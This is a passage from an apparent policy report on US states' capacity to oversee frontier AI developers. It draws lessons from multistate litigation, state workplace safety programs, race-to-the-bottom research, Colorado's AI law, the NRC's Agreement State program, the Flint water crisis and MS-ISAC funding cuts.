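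A state that acts alone can fare badly, as the opioid cases show. West Virginia settled with the three largest drug distributors in 2017 and 2019 for about $73 million in total. In 2022 its cities and counties settled with the same companies for $400 million. Oklahoma took Johnson & Johnson to trial alone and won $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court threw out the judgment two years later, ruling that the trial judge had stretched public nuisance law too far. That ruling does not bind California, though OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite it. Most states shared in a $26 billion settlement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson.

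Contingency fees, which pay lawyers a share of the money recovered, suit AI safety cases less well than tobacco and opioid cases. They worked there because the states had spent billions on treatment and could sue to recover it. In a case like California's, a state mainly wants an order to test models more safely, which produces no money to share with a law firm. States could instead share the cost of salaried lawyers and experts. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, probably more than many small states have for all their consumer cases.

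States that bring a joint case against a developer can end up settling for what the least prepared state will accept. If only one of fifteen state offices has examined the developer's logs, the other fourteen may prefer an early settlement with a large, publicized penalty. The states could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that a technical committee will review any proposed change to the developer's practices.

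### Checking that the developer complies

An order to "test models safely" would be nearly impossible to enforce, because OpenAI and the state would disagree about what it meant. A useful order would require, for example, that a test environment have no route to the internet and that a named person respond to certain alerts within an hour. Someone would then have to inspect the systems for years, while the developer replaces its models and tools.

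California has already had difficulty overseeing a developer. In 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta's office let OpenAI restructure its for-profit business in return for commitments. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition is a campaign group with its own view of what OpenAI owes the public, but its new evidence came from a private lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. States cannot count on such lawsuits to reveal whether a company has kept its commitments.

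Outside assessors can help, but they can also miss serious problems. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission order required Facebook to have its privacy program assessed every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls were working. A year later, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Facebook had found out about the leak in December 2015, during the period PwC covered. A state that relies on an assessor needs at least one employee who can read the assessment critically.

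A settlement can pay for this work. Under the 1998 tobacco agreement, the companies paid $50 million into a fund that helps states enforce it. An AI settlement could cover several years of an engineer's salary, giving a small state a specialist it could not otherwise afford.

### Evidence from state-run workplace safety programs

State workplace safety programs have investigated and penalized employers for half a century. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico inspect both private and public employers, and a few other states inspect only public ones. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers private employers where states do not. It pays up to half the cost of an approved state program, but many states pay more than half because federal grants have not kept up with costs.

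A state's standards and enforcement must be "at least as effective" as OSHA's. Written standards are easy to compare because many states copy the federal ones word for word, but enforcement is much harder to compare. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2011 that OSHA had not determined whether the state programs met this requirement. The agency counted activities, such as inspections, without knowing how much they improved safety. OSHA also had not established how effective its own program was, so it had no baseline for judging the states.

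State workplace safety programs cover about 40 percent of workers but carry out more than half of all inspections. However, their average fine for a serious violation has recently been about half the federal one, according to figures from the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions. In a study of construction, the economist and legal scholar Alison Morantz (2009) also found that state inspectors cited fewer violations and imposed lower fines than federal inspectors. Her evidence on safety was harder to interpret because the results for deaths and reported injuries differed in direction.

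A state program that inspects often and gets hazards fixed quickly may protect workers better than one that inspects rarely and imposes higher fines. But some programs plainly lack skilled staff. After a series of deaths on Las Vegas building sites, OSHA reviewed Nevada's program in 2009 and found poorly trained investigators and too few citations for the most serious kind of violation. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that state programs had trouble hiring and keeping inspectors, partly because of low pay.

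Injury rates seem like the obvious way to settle the matter, but they can mislead for several reasons:

- **States have different industries.** Wyoming runs its own program and North Dakota does not, yet both usually have among the highest rates of workplace deaths, because many people there work in oil fields, on ranches and on long roads.
- **Employers record the injuries.** A strict program may make them report more, so its state looks more dangerous than one where employers hide accidents.
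- **Deaths are few in small states.** A state that averages ten a year could easily have seven one year and thirteen the next by chance.
- **States chose whether to run a program.** Those that did may have differed from the others before the first inspector was hired.

All four problems would be worse for AI. Developers write the incident reports, a handful of companies account for nearly all of them, and a catastrophe may never happen under either a good program or a bad one. If Congress applied an "at least as effective" test to state AI offices, it would need some other way to compare them. One option would be to give every office the same invented case, with a developer's report, a set of logs and a hidden false explanation, and record which offices found the false explanation and how long they took. Congress would also have to give the case to a federal team, or it would repeat OSHA's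 mistake of having no federal result to compare the states with.

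## Checking whether states compete by weakening oversight

State workplace safety programs may impose lower fines than the federal agency partly because they lack trained inspectors, a shortage that more funding could fix. But a state may also penalize employers lightly because it fears losing them to another state, and then better inspectors would make little difference. In a race to the bottom, states try to attract or keep business by making their rules or enforcement weaker than each would otherwise choose.

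### The race as a two-state game

The argument has four premises:

- Firms can move, or can choose where to put new investment.
- A state's rules affect where they go.
- States value the investment enough to give up some protection for it.
- Each state responds to what its rivals do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states compete for AI investment worth 6 in total. If their rules are equally strict, each gets half. If only one is lax, that state gets all the investment. Strict oversight is worth 2 to a state's own residents, after subtracting its cost.

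| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by being lax, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states end up with 3, although each would get 5 if both stayed strict.

The outcome depends on how much of the investment would move in response to the rules. If only half would, a lax state facing a strict one gets 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would get by staying strict. With these numbers, the race to weaken oversight starts only when more than two-thirds of the investment would move. But officials act on what they believe, so if they wrongly think all of it would move, both states give up their oversight and gain nothing.

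Weak oversight alone is not evidence of a race, because spillovers also lead states to do too little, even if no firm can move.

### Revesz's objection and Engel's reply

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, challenged the race-to-the-bottom argument in 1992 and restated his objection in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). He compares states to sellers that offer firms the right to locate within their borders in exchange for paying taxes and following rules. Competition among sellers is usually good for everyone, he argues, so people who think competition among states is harmful should explain why.

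Revesz relies on a model that Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, states compete for capital that moves freely, and each sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More capital raises wages, and pollution stays inside the state. Each state sets the tax just high enough to cover the services the capital uses, such as police and fire protection. It tightens the pollution limit until a further cut in pollution would cost residents as much in wages as it is worth to them. These choices are also best for the country.

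The model and the game differ because a state in the game gains by taking investment from its neighbor, even though the country as a whole gains nothing. In the model, taking a little more capital from a neighbor is worth nothing in itself once the tax only covers the cost of services.

In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) explains that the effect of competition on pollution limits depends on how states tax capital. States that tax it more heavily will relax their limits too much, because each new factory brings in extra revenue, while states that subsidize it will make their limits too strict. He concludes that theory cannot justify general federal minimum standards, since competition might equally call for federal maximums. He adds that a federal standard can shift competition to other regulations. If Congress stops a state from offering lax pollution rules, for example,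 the state may relax its worker safety rules instead.

In *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (1997), Kirsten Engel surveyed state environmental regulators and reviewed studies of where firms locate. She found that many states relaxed their standards to attract or keep industry, but that standards had so little effect on where firms located that those states were unlikely to gain much.

Revesz replied that Engel herself accepts that the direction of the error is hard to predict. This is fair as a point about theory, but the officials in her survey described relaxing standards, which is evidence about direction. A weakness of the survey is that regulators who want stronger rules have a reason to blame competition for weak ones. A later article, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, used another survey and also found state regulators sensitive to how their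 decisions affect industry. Neither result shows how much enforcement changed.

### Tests using enforcement records

In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), political scientist David Konisky studied states' annual enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. These laws set minimum standards, but states do much of the inspecting and penalizing, so a state can be lenient without changing its rules.

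The test uses a spatial lag model, which in simplified form is:

enforcement in a state = ρ × (average enforcement in rival states) + other factors

The average gives more weight to closer economic rivals. The other factors include the state's economy and politics. If ρ is 0.3 and rivals cut their inspections by ten, the model predicts the state will cut its own by three. A ρ of zero would mean the state ignores its rivals.

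A positive ρ does not by itself show a race to the bottom, because states might also follow each other upward. If states are racing to the bottom, each should respond to more lenient rivals, since it could lose business to them, and ignore stricter ones. Konisky found clear evidence that states respond to rivals, but they responded to both stricter and more lenient ones, which supports a race to the top about as well as a race to the bottom.

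Other early studies reached conflicting results. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied surface mining and found that states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their rivals', but not when it was weaker. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) found nearly the opposite. In their data on what manufacturers spent to reduce pollution, states followed stricter neighbors.

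One explanation might be that only vulnerable states race to weaken regulation. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, a conference paper (Konisky, 2007), compared states by the size and growth of their economies, the mobility of their industries and how much those industries pollute. It found modest evidence that states with smaller economies were more likely to respond to their rivals, while the other factors did not seem to matter. Those smaller states would also find it hardest to pay for an AI oversight team.

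*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Neal Woods, used 35 years of data on mining and air pollution and found the asymmetric pattern that Konisky's earlier study did not. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Looser federal supervision might explain this, but other policies also change with the president.

The newer result deserves more weight because it covers more than twice as many years, but it leaves out water pollution and hazardous waste, which the 2007 study included. All these studies also have to separate a state's responses to its rivals from pressures that affect many states at once. If a cut in federal grants makes ten neighboring states lay off inspectors, the states may appear to be copying each other.

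### How the premises apply to AI

A developer can't escape a state's frontier AI law by moving its headquarters if the law covers any developer serving the state's residents. To escape California's law, a company would have to stop serving Californians. Moving could still put some unreleased models outside a state's law, and it would weaken California's case for a nationwide shutdown power.

Data centers are much more mobile, at least before construction starts. A company can train a model in Texas and offer it in California. California's frontier law would still apply to the model, but Texas would get the construction work and property taxes.

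Access to electricity usually matters far more than safety paperwork in deciding where to build a large data center. Complying with all three frontier laws might cost a developer about $4 million a year, on the rough estimate used earlier, while a large data center costs billions. Tax breaks are also much larger than the compliance cost. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

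The size of Virginia's tax break leaves little doubt that states value the investment. But Revesz's point about taxes makes the effect on oversight harder to predict. A county that collects large property taxes from data centers has a reason to relax its rules to attract more of them, while a state that has given up most of its tax revenue from them has less reason to do so.

States respond to each other's laws. New York and Illinois copied California's law, and Illinois added independent audits, which looks more like competition to strengthen oversight than to weaken it. But New York also reduced its penalties to bring its law closer to California's. Governor Hochul may have wanted to keep companies in New York, or to give them one set of rules.

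Lenient enforcement is the hardest kind of competition to detect because it doesn't require changing the statute. A governor can promise a developer favorable treatment, and an attorney general can drop a case. Most states elect their attorneys general separately from the governor, which makes such promises harder for a governor to keep.

### The California effect

A large state's strict rules can also spread. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards. Congress let California set stricter standards than the national ones, and from 1977 it let other states adopt them. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon, and making one cleaner car was often cheaper than making two versions. In 1990 Congress tightened the national standards to roughly California's level.

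The California effect works best for rules about the product itself. Carmakers have to change a car to sell it in California, but a rule on air pollution from car factories affects only factories in the state. A frontier model is like the car, since developers generally offer one version nationwide. States can undercut each other on rules for data centers' water and electricity use because, like the factory rule, these apply only to facilities in the state.

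The effect also depends on companies expecting the large state to enforce its rules, and they have less reason to expect that if the state lacks technical staff. The federal government can stop the effect too, by blocking the state's rules. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for California's newest car standards, and a federal law preempting state rules on frontier AI could block SB 53.

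### The warnings about SB 1047

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever the company was based.

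Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody can know what companies would have done under it. He mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

SB 53 is a weaker test because it requires less of developers, but major developers stayed in San Francisco after it passed, and OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen it. Elon Musk's decisions also fit poorly with the theory that regulation drives companies out of a state. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and transgender students. A month later he supported SB 1047.

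Relocation may matter more in private negotiations. When Attorney General Bonta let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, he listed the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won, so the state could have lost something if the talks had failed. A regulator that bargains over a company's location has a reason to accept weaker safety terms in return, though this case does not show that Bonta did so.

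### What happened to Colorado's AI law

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, but the law never took effect. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
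| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs SB 24-205, due to start in February 2026 |
| August 2025 | A special session delays the start to June 30, 2026 |
| March 2026 | Polis releases language for a replacement |
| April 9, 2026 | xAI, Musk's AI company, sues to block the act |
| April 24, 2026 | The US Justice Department joins xAI's side |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal magistrate judge approves a pause in enforcement |
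| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, SB 26-189 |
| January 1, 2027 | The replacement is due to take effect |

xAI argued that the act violated its rights to free speech, due process and equal protection, and the dormant Commerce Clause. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the Justice Department's intervention was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's December order.

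Both sides had asked for the April order, which did not rule on those arguments. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, xAI will have 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request a preliminary injunction. The attorney general will not enforce the old act until 14 days after the court decides that request. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, interprets the pause as covering the replacement too. If that is right, companies will have duties from January 1 that the state has agreed not to enforce yet.

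The replacement removed much of the preventive work. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) lists risk management programs, annual impact assessments and broad duties to prevent discrimination among the removed requirements. People still have a right to notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, correction of wrong data, and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 most companies get 60 days to fix a violation. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift toward real-world outcomes. That is partly right, but an impact assessment could reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions that a rejected applicant can't see from one.

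Four pressures could explain the change, and the dates help to separate them.

The evidence is strongest for **industry lobbying**. Companies pushed for changes from the start, and legislators in the 2025 special session settled for delaying the law after talks about who should be liable broke down. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* shows that Polis's proposal addressed the same dispute by making developers liable only when customers used their systems as designed. The lobbying has continued. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked for more time to comply at an October hearing on the new law's rules. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

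Federal pressure cannot explain the first delay, which came four months before Trump's order. Polis also released his replacement language before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably affected the timing, and LawFuel, a legal news site, says the legislature sped up the bill in response. But the Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, so fear of the Trump administration is unlikely to be the only reason it passed. Federal pressure continued after the law was replaced. In July, a federal proposal still singled out the repealed act, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

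**Competition with other states** is harder to separate from lobbying, because companies often lobby by warning that they will invest elsewhere. When Polis signed the original act, he wrote that he was concerned about its effect on Colorado's technology industry. Colorado was also much stricter than most states and then moved toward them, which is the pattern Woods found in mining. But not every other state was becoming more lenient. A new Connecticut AI law, which includes a duty to disclose whether layoffs involved AI, began to apply in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Companies would also have gained little by moving their headquarters, because a Texas bank that used AI to reject a Colorado borrower could still have fallen under the act.

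The evidence is weakest for **lack of capacity**. The legislature delayed the act in a session called mainly to fix a budget shortfall, and the cost of carrying out the act was part of the debate. The duties the legislature later dropped are among the hardest for an office without technical staff to check. But if a staff shortage had been the main problem, the state could have phased in the duties as it hired people.

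Colorado's case therefore mostly shows how a local industry can weaken a law, though federal pressure sped up the weakening at the end. It is only a rough guide to frontier laws, because those apply to a handful of developers, while thousands of employers, banks and hospitals had a reason to oppose Colorado's act.

### Signs to track

Most signs of a race also have innocent explanations, so an observer needs to look at what happened just before each change.

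| Sign | What would suggest competition | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing cuts | AI positions disappear after a developer announces a local project | A hiring freeze across the whole government |
| Unused powers | The state asks no questions about an incident that other states are investigating | The incident did not affect its residents |
| Exemptions tied to investment | A data center agreement includes relief from AI rules | A short pilot program with published results |
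| Limits on the state's own agencies | A new law bars rules stricter than the federal ones | A wish for uniform national rules |
| Repeated delays | Each delay follows a warning that companies will leave | The state has not finished writing its rules |

Many states bar their environmental regulators from setting stricter pollution limits than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. Montana passed a similar law for AI in 2025, the Right to Compute Act, which lets the government restrict the use of computing resources only where the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as public safety.

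Promises of lenient enforcement also matter. Colorado's attorney general has said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" of the new law while companies adjust. In a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this promise does not bind future decisions and asks for a delay of at least twelve months. A temporary promise is fairly harmless if the office later starts bringing ordinary cases, but it would be more worrying if the office were still making the same promise in 2029.

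Another government could test whether the state is unable or unwilling to investigate by offering it a free investigator. A state short of experts would probably accept, while one protecting a local investment would have a reason to refuse.

A statistical test like Konisky's will not work for frontier AI laws for many years, because only three states have such laws. Observers can still start collecting the data now. January 2027, when reporting starts in New York and Illinois, is a good time to record how many AI specialists each of the three states employs, how many questions it sends developers, and how many investigations it has open.

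## Sharing experts and keeping a federal backstop

A state with too few AI specialists can hire more or borrow someone else's. Borrowing is usually cheaper and faster, but it works only while the lender is willing. A federal backstop adds protection by letting the national government audit a state's work and step in when the state fails.

### Four ways to borrow expertise

| Method | Legal step | Main weakness |
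|---|---|---|
| Interstate compact | Each legislature passes the same text, and some compacts also need the consent of Congress | Slow to pass and to amend |
| Shared testing staff | A contract between agencies, and laws that let them share confidential reports | Two states may need the team on the same day |
| Relying on another state's review | A statute or regulation that accepts the other state's findings | One state's mistake spreads to the others |
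| National technical help | A federal program, or an agreement with a federal agency | The federal government can end it |

A compact is a contract between states that also has the force of law in each of them. The Supreme Court requires congressional consent only when a compact would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense, although the Constitution appears to require it for every compact. All fifty states belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. After a governor declares an emergency, other states can send staff, and the state that asked for help pays the costs. An AI investigator could travel under this compact today, but a state may keep its staff if it needs them at home.

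A compact can also set up a joint body to do technical reviews, as many states have done for life insurance policies. But in 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the joint body's standard could not override a Colorado statute, partly because Congress had not approved the compact. An insurer had followed the standard, which let it refuse to pay for suicides in a policy's first two years, while the statute allowed only one year. A joint AI testing body could run into the same problem if its standards conflicted with a member state's frontier AI law.

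Sharing staff by contract is simpler. If ten small states split the cost of the five-person team, about $1.45 million a year, each would pay about $145,000. Wyoming's cost would fall from $2.47 per resident to about 25 cents. The states should agree in advance which incidents the team handles first, because the state that hosts the team will be tempted to put its own incidents first.

A state that relies on another's review can still check some of the work. Companies licensed to use radioactive materials in one state can often work temporarily in another on the same license. Mississippi had 27 such companies over about two years and inspected 10 of them, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mississippi Final IMPEP Report* (2025). A state without staff who can test AI models could similarly accept California's assessment of a developer's safety framework and ask an outside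 expert to recheck one framework a year.

The federal government can help a state by lending it even one employee. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency assign an employee to a state for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. CAISI, the federal AI testing center, could lend a state a model tester under this law, but would then have one fewer itself.

### How a state takes over radioactive materials

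Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to look for cracks in pipes. Since 1959, federal law has let states take over regulating many of these uses by signing an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor. This "Agreement State" program is the fullest American model for transferring technical safety work, because the law covers everything from a state's application to the return of its powers to the federal government.

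Indiana became the 41st Agreement State on September 30, 2026 (gHale, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*, 2026). In March, the other 40 oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 radioactive material licenses (NRC, *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses*, 2026). Indiana's transfer brings the state share to about 90 percent. State programs range from 14 licenses in Wyoming to 1,563 in California.

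NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* describes how a state applies. The governor sends a letter of intent, and the state submits its laws, regulations, procedures and evidence of staff qualifications. The governor then certifies that the program is adequate. NRC staff assess it, the public comments, and the commissioners vote. The program must be "adequate" to protect health and safety and "compatible" with the NRC's own. If the program meets the legal conditions, the NRC must sign the agreement.

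NRC (2026) assessed Indiana against 28 criteria. It checked that supervisors had at least five years of experience in radiation protection and that the state had forecast its workload. Indiana's staff had also accompanied federal inspectors on visits to the companies they would later regulate. The NRC found some inconsistencies in the state's regulations but recommended approval after Indiana promised to fix them in its next rulemaking.

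Indiana will oversee 213 licenses with the equivalent of four full-time professional and technical staff. In 2025, after a long recovery from a failed review, Mississippi had 222 licenses and the equivalent of 8.5 such staff. This does not show that Indiana has too few, because Mississippi had deliberately hired more people than it needed at the time and several were still training. But Indiana would lose half its team if two people left.

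States often have some relevant experience when they apply, because they already regulate X-ray machines. They have much less experience relevant to frontier AI. An entry test for AI oversight would therefore have to examine what staff can do, as well as their degrees and years in related jobs.

### What stays federal

The NRC keeps authority over all nuclear reactors, uranium enrichment plants, imports and exports, and rules needed for national security. Agreement States mostly regulate hospitals, universities and industrial firms, which are numerous and spread across the country.

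Current AI oversight in the United States is close to the reverse of the nuclear division, because the only binding laws on developers of the most powerful models are state laws. A transfer that copied the nuclear division would leave testing frontier models to a national body. States would handle the local consequences of incidents and check the products their residents and agencies use.

A state can also take on work in stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its limited agreement with Wyoming, effective April 30, to cover certain radioactive material recovered during mineral processing (NRC, 2026). Similarly, a state could begin by receiving AI incident reports and add technical investigations once it had the staff.

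Indiana adopted most of its technical rules by reference to the NRC's. The NRC is revising its regulations under a 2025 executive order, and Agreement States will have to update theirs within a set time. The NRC requires states to match some of its rules almost exactly, so a weaker federal rule could reduce protection in all 41 Agreement States at once. States get some influence in return, because the NRC includes their staff in many of the groups that draft rules and guidance (NRC, 2026).

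### How reviews score a state

A team of federal and state reviewers examines each program every few years. NRC's *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2019), the agency's handbook for these reviews, sets out five indicators that apply to every program:

- staffing and training
- whether inspections happen on time
- the quality of inspections
- the quality of licensing decisions
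- the response to incidents and allegations

Reviewers also check a state's laws and regulations, along with any specialized work it does. They go with inspectors on visits and read a sample of files. Each indicator gets one of three ratings: satisfactory; satisfactory, but needs improvement; or unsatisfactory. For many criteria, the rating depends on how often a problem appears. For example, a program needs improvement if its inspection findings are poorly supported in "more than a few, but less than most" cases, and it is unsatisfactory if they are poorly supported in most cases.

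A board of senior NRC managers then meets with a representative of the Agreement States, and its chair decides the final ratings. The regional manager on the board should not come from the region that deals with the state under review. A poor result can lead to five steps.

| Step | What can lead to it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Two indicators need improvement | Informal extra contact |
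| Heightened oversight | One indicator is unsatisfactory, or three need improvement | An improvement plan, progress reports and regular calls |
| Probation | Serious problems persist, or the state has failed to respond to incidents that affect public health | Close federal involvement while the state makes repairs |
| Suspension | The public needs immediate protection, or the state is breaking the terms of the law | The NRC takes back all or part of the work for a time |
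| Termination | The program is inadequate and nobody has made up for it, or probation has failed | The NRC takes the work back |

The commissioners themselves must approve the last three. A state can appeal against monitoring or heightened oversight to the agency's top staff official.

The NRC scores its own regional programs on the same five indicators it uses for state programs. OSHA had no such baseline when it tried to judge whether state workplace programs were "at least as effective" as its own. The NRC's reviews measure the quality of a program's work rather than the number of people it has protected from radiation. Measuring the quality of the work may also be the best available approach for AI oversight, since catastrophes are too rare for their number to show how well a program is working.

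### Mississippi's probation

The director of Mississippi's program, the head of its radioactive materials team and two inspectors resigned or retired in November 2021. The new director, Ron Rogers, described what followed in *Being on "NRC Probation"*, the Mississippi Agreement State Program's August 2025 presentation to other state directors. In 2022, five of the office's 18 positions were vacant, and only one of its radioactive materials inspectors was fully qualified.

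Reviewers found the program deficient in February 2022, and the NRC placed it under heightened oversight, then on probation in September. NRC (2022) announced that the program was incompatible with the federal one and unsatisfactory in several areas, but that the weaknesses posed no immediate risk to the public. It was only the second time the agency had put a state on probation, according to NRC (2023).

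Poor work can put many licenses in doubt. In one of the repairs, reviewers told Mississippi to recheck all the medical licenses it had issued since April 2017 to make sure the doctors, pharmacists and physicists named on them were qualified. The state did so and amended the licenses that had problems.

Mississippi also raised its fees by 25 percent and expanded the office to 26 positions. Probation ended in November 2023, and the review board returned the state to routine oversight in July 2025. By then only 2 of its 105 higher-priority and initial inspections had been late. The recovery took nearly three and a half years from the failed review. A federal backstop for AI oversight would need a way to cover a state's work during a recovery that long.

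States richer than Mississippi have also had trouble. NRC's *Enhanced Oversight Status Chart* (2024) listed New York, Washington and Arkansas under heightened oversight alongside Mississippi. Washington's radiation office struggled even with 79 positions. Its director, Jill Wood, told the same conference that a key team had gone through eight supervisors between 2018 and 2024. Pay for the office's specialists had been 35 percent below industry standards, and the state had not adjusted their salaries between 2007 and July 2025.

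Federal attention can worsen a staff shortage before it helps. Wood said that the time her staff spent with the NRC left less for inspections, and that the stress increased the risk of burnout. Rogers listed the belief that the NRC "will fix your issues" as a myth. The reviews identified Mississippi's problems, but the state still had to find the people and most of the money. The NRC does help with training and some travel. Its *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026) includes an offer to pay for state representatives to attend the program's annual meeting.

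### Idaho's return of its powers

A state can also decide it no longer wants the work. Idaho had been an Agreement State since 1968 and, according to an NRC staff paper, had funded its program adequately for many years. On March 25, 1991, Governor Cecil Andrus wrote to return the agreement because of "severe budget constraints" and for other reasons.

According to NRC's *Regulatory Agreement, Idaho* (1991), the commission made the required legal finding on April 11 and resumed its authority on April 26, about a month after the governor's letter. Idaho's licenses became federal ones, so companies did not have to reapply and regulation continued without a gap.

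This was possible because the NRC still had inspectors and rules of its own. It is less clear that the agency could take over a large state's licenses. Before Indiana's transfer, the NRC held 1,824 licenses across the country, so taking back California's 1,563 would have nearly doubled its caseload. NRC figures also show that the agency is losing staff, with 72 hires and 357 departures in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026.

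Reviews are also becoming less frequent. In March 2026 the NRC extended the usual interval from four years to five for programs with no unsatisfactory ratings, and from five to six for the strongest, according to NRC's *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles* (2026). This saves staff time and rewards good work. But Mississippi's next full review is now due in February 2030, and Rogers warned in 2025 that losing one key person could cause trouble again. A meeting halfway through the cycle may reveal a decline if the state reports it.

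### Flint's water crisis

The federal government can have the power to step in and still be too slow to use it. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, most states enforce the national standards, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can still issue emergency orders when contamination threatens people's health and state and local authorities have not acted to protect them.

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River to save money. Michigan's environmental department did not require the city to treat the water to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into people's tap water.

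| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | A resident tells the EPA about high lead levels in her water |
| April 2015 | Michigan officials tell the EPA that Flint has no corrosion treatment |
| June 24, 2015 | An EPA drinking water specialist, Miguel Del Toral, describes the danger in an internal memo |
| October 16, 2015 | Flint goes back to buying treated water from Detroit's system |
| January 21, 2016 | The EPA issues an emergency order |

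The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan, Demonstrates a Need to Clarify EPA* (2016) found that the agency's Chicago office had the authority and enough information to act as early as June 2015. The Chicago office acted seven months later, according to the Inspector General's announcement, *Office of Inspector General issues 'management alert' to spur preventative actions now* (2016). By then Flint had been back on Detroit's water for three months, but its damaged pipes were still a danger.

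The delay was partly a legal mistake. According to Government Executive's *IG Faults EPA for Not Intervening Seven Months Sooner in Flint* (2016), officials wrongly concluded that they lacked the authority to issue a federal order because Michigan was already acting, even though the state's actions were not protecting residents. The words "have not acted" left room for that reading, because a state that holds meetings and orders more tests has taken some action.

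The inspector general's final report also blamed management. *Management weakness delayed U.S. EPA Flint response* (Wilson, 2018) describes the report's findings that the regional office had no clear roles or procedures for assessing risk, and that its focus on collaborating with Michigan kept it from overseeing the state effectively. This finding is awkward because collaboration is also how weak programs recover. Rogers advised other directors to build trusted relationships with NRC staff. An agency can collaborate with a state and still oversee it effectively if the officials who work with the state every day are not the ones who decide whether to overrule it.

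The NRC's power to suspend an agreement in an emergency is vague in some of the same ways. The agency can act without a hearing if a state has failed to contain a danger "within a reasonable time". If an AI model is still running outside its developer's control, officials could run out of time to stop the harm while debating what is reasonable.

### The loss of a shared cybersecurity center

Since the early 2000s, state and local governments have shared technical staff through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. MS-ISAC analysts watch for cyberattacks around the clock, warn members about new threats, and help them recover from break-ins. A town with one computer technician could call the same experts as a large state. Membership was free because the federal government paid much of the cost, and more than 18,000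 organizations joined.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the center's federal funder, cut part of its support in March 2025 and ended the funding agreement on September 30. The nonprofit spent its own money to keep services going in the meantime, then began charging for membership on October 1, with fees based on each member's budget. The federal cybersecurity grants for states also lapsed on September 30.

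The agency said it would help states directly, including with free scans for security weaknesses. That may be enough for some governments, but a scan does not replace an analyst who has just seen the same attack in another county.

Fees are a more stable source of income than a federal agreement that one agency can end. But fees also push out the members that most need help, since a state with its own security team can pay easily and a small town may not be able to. Each departure also hurts the remaining members, because the center learns about attacks from its members' networks. Oates's theory predicts that towns will undervalue membership for this reason. A state can correct for this by buying membership for all its local governments. Retention among small governments is more important to track than retention among states.

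A shared AI incident center would face the same risk. States that plan to depend on one should ask for at least a full budget cycle's notice (two years in Texas) before federal funding ends. They should also keep copies of the center's procedures and past warnings.

### How the European Union divides the work

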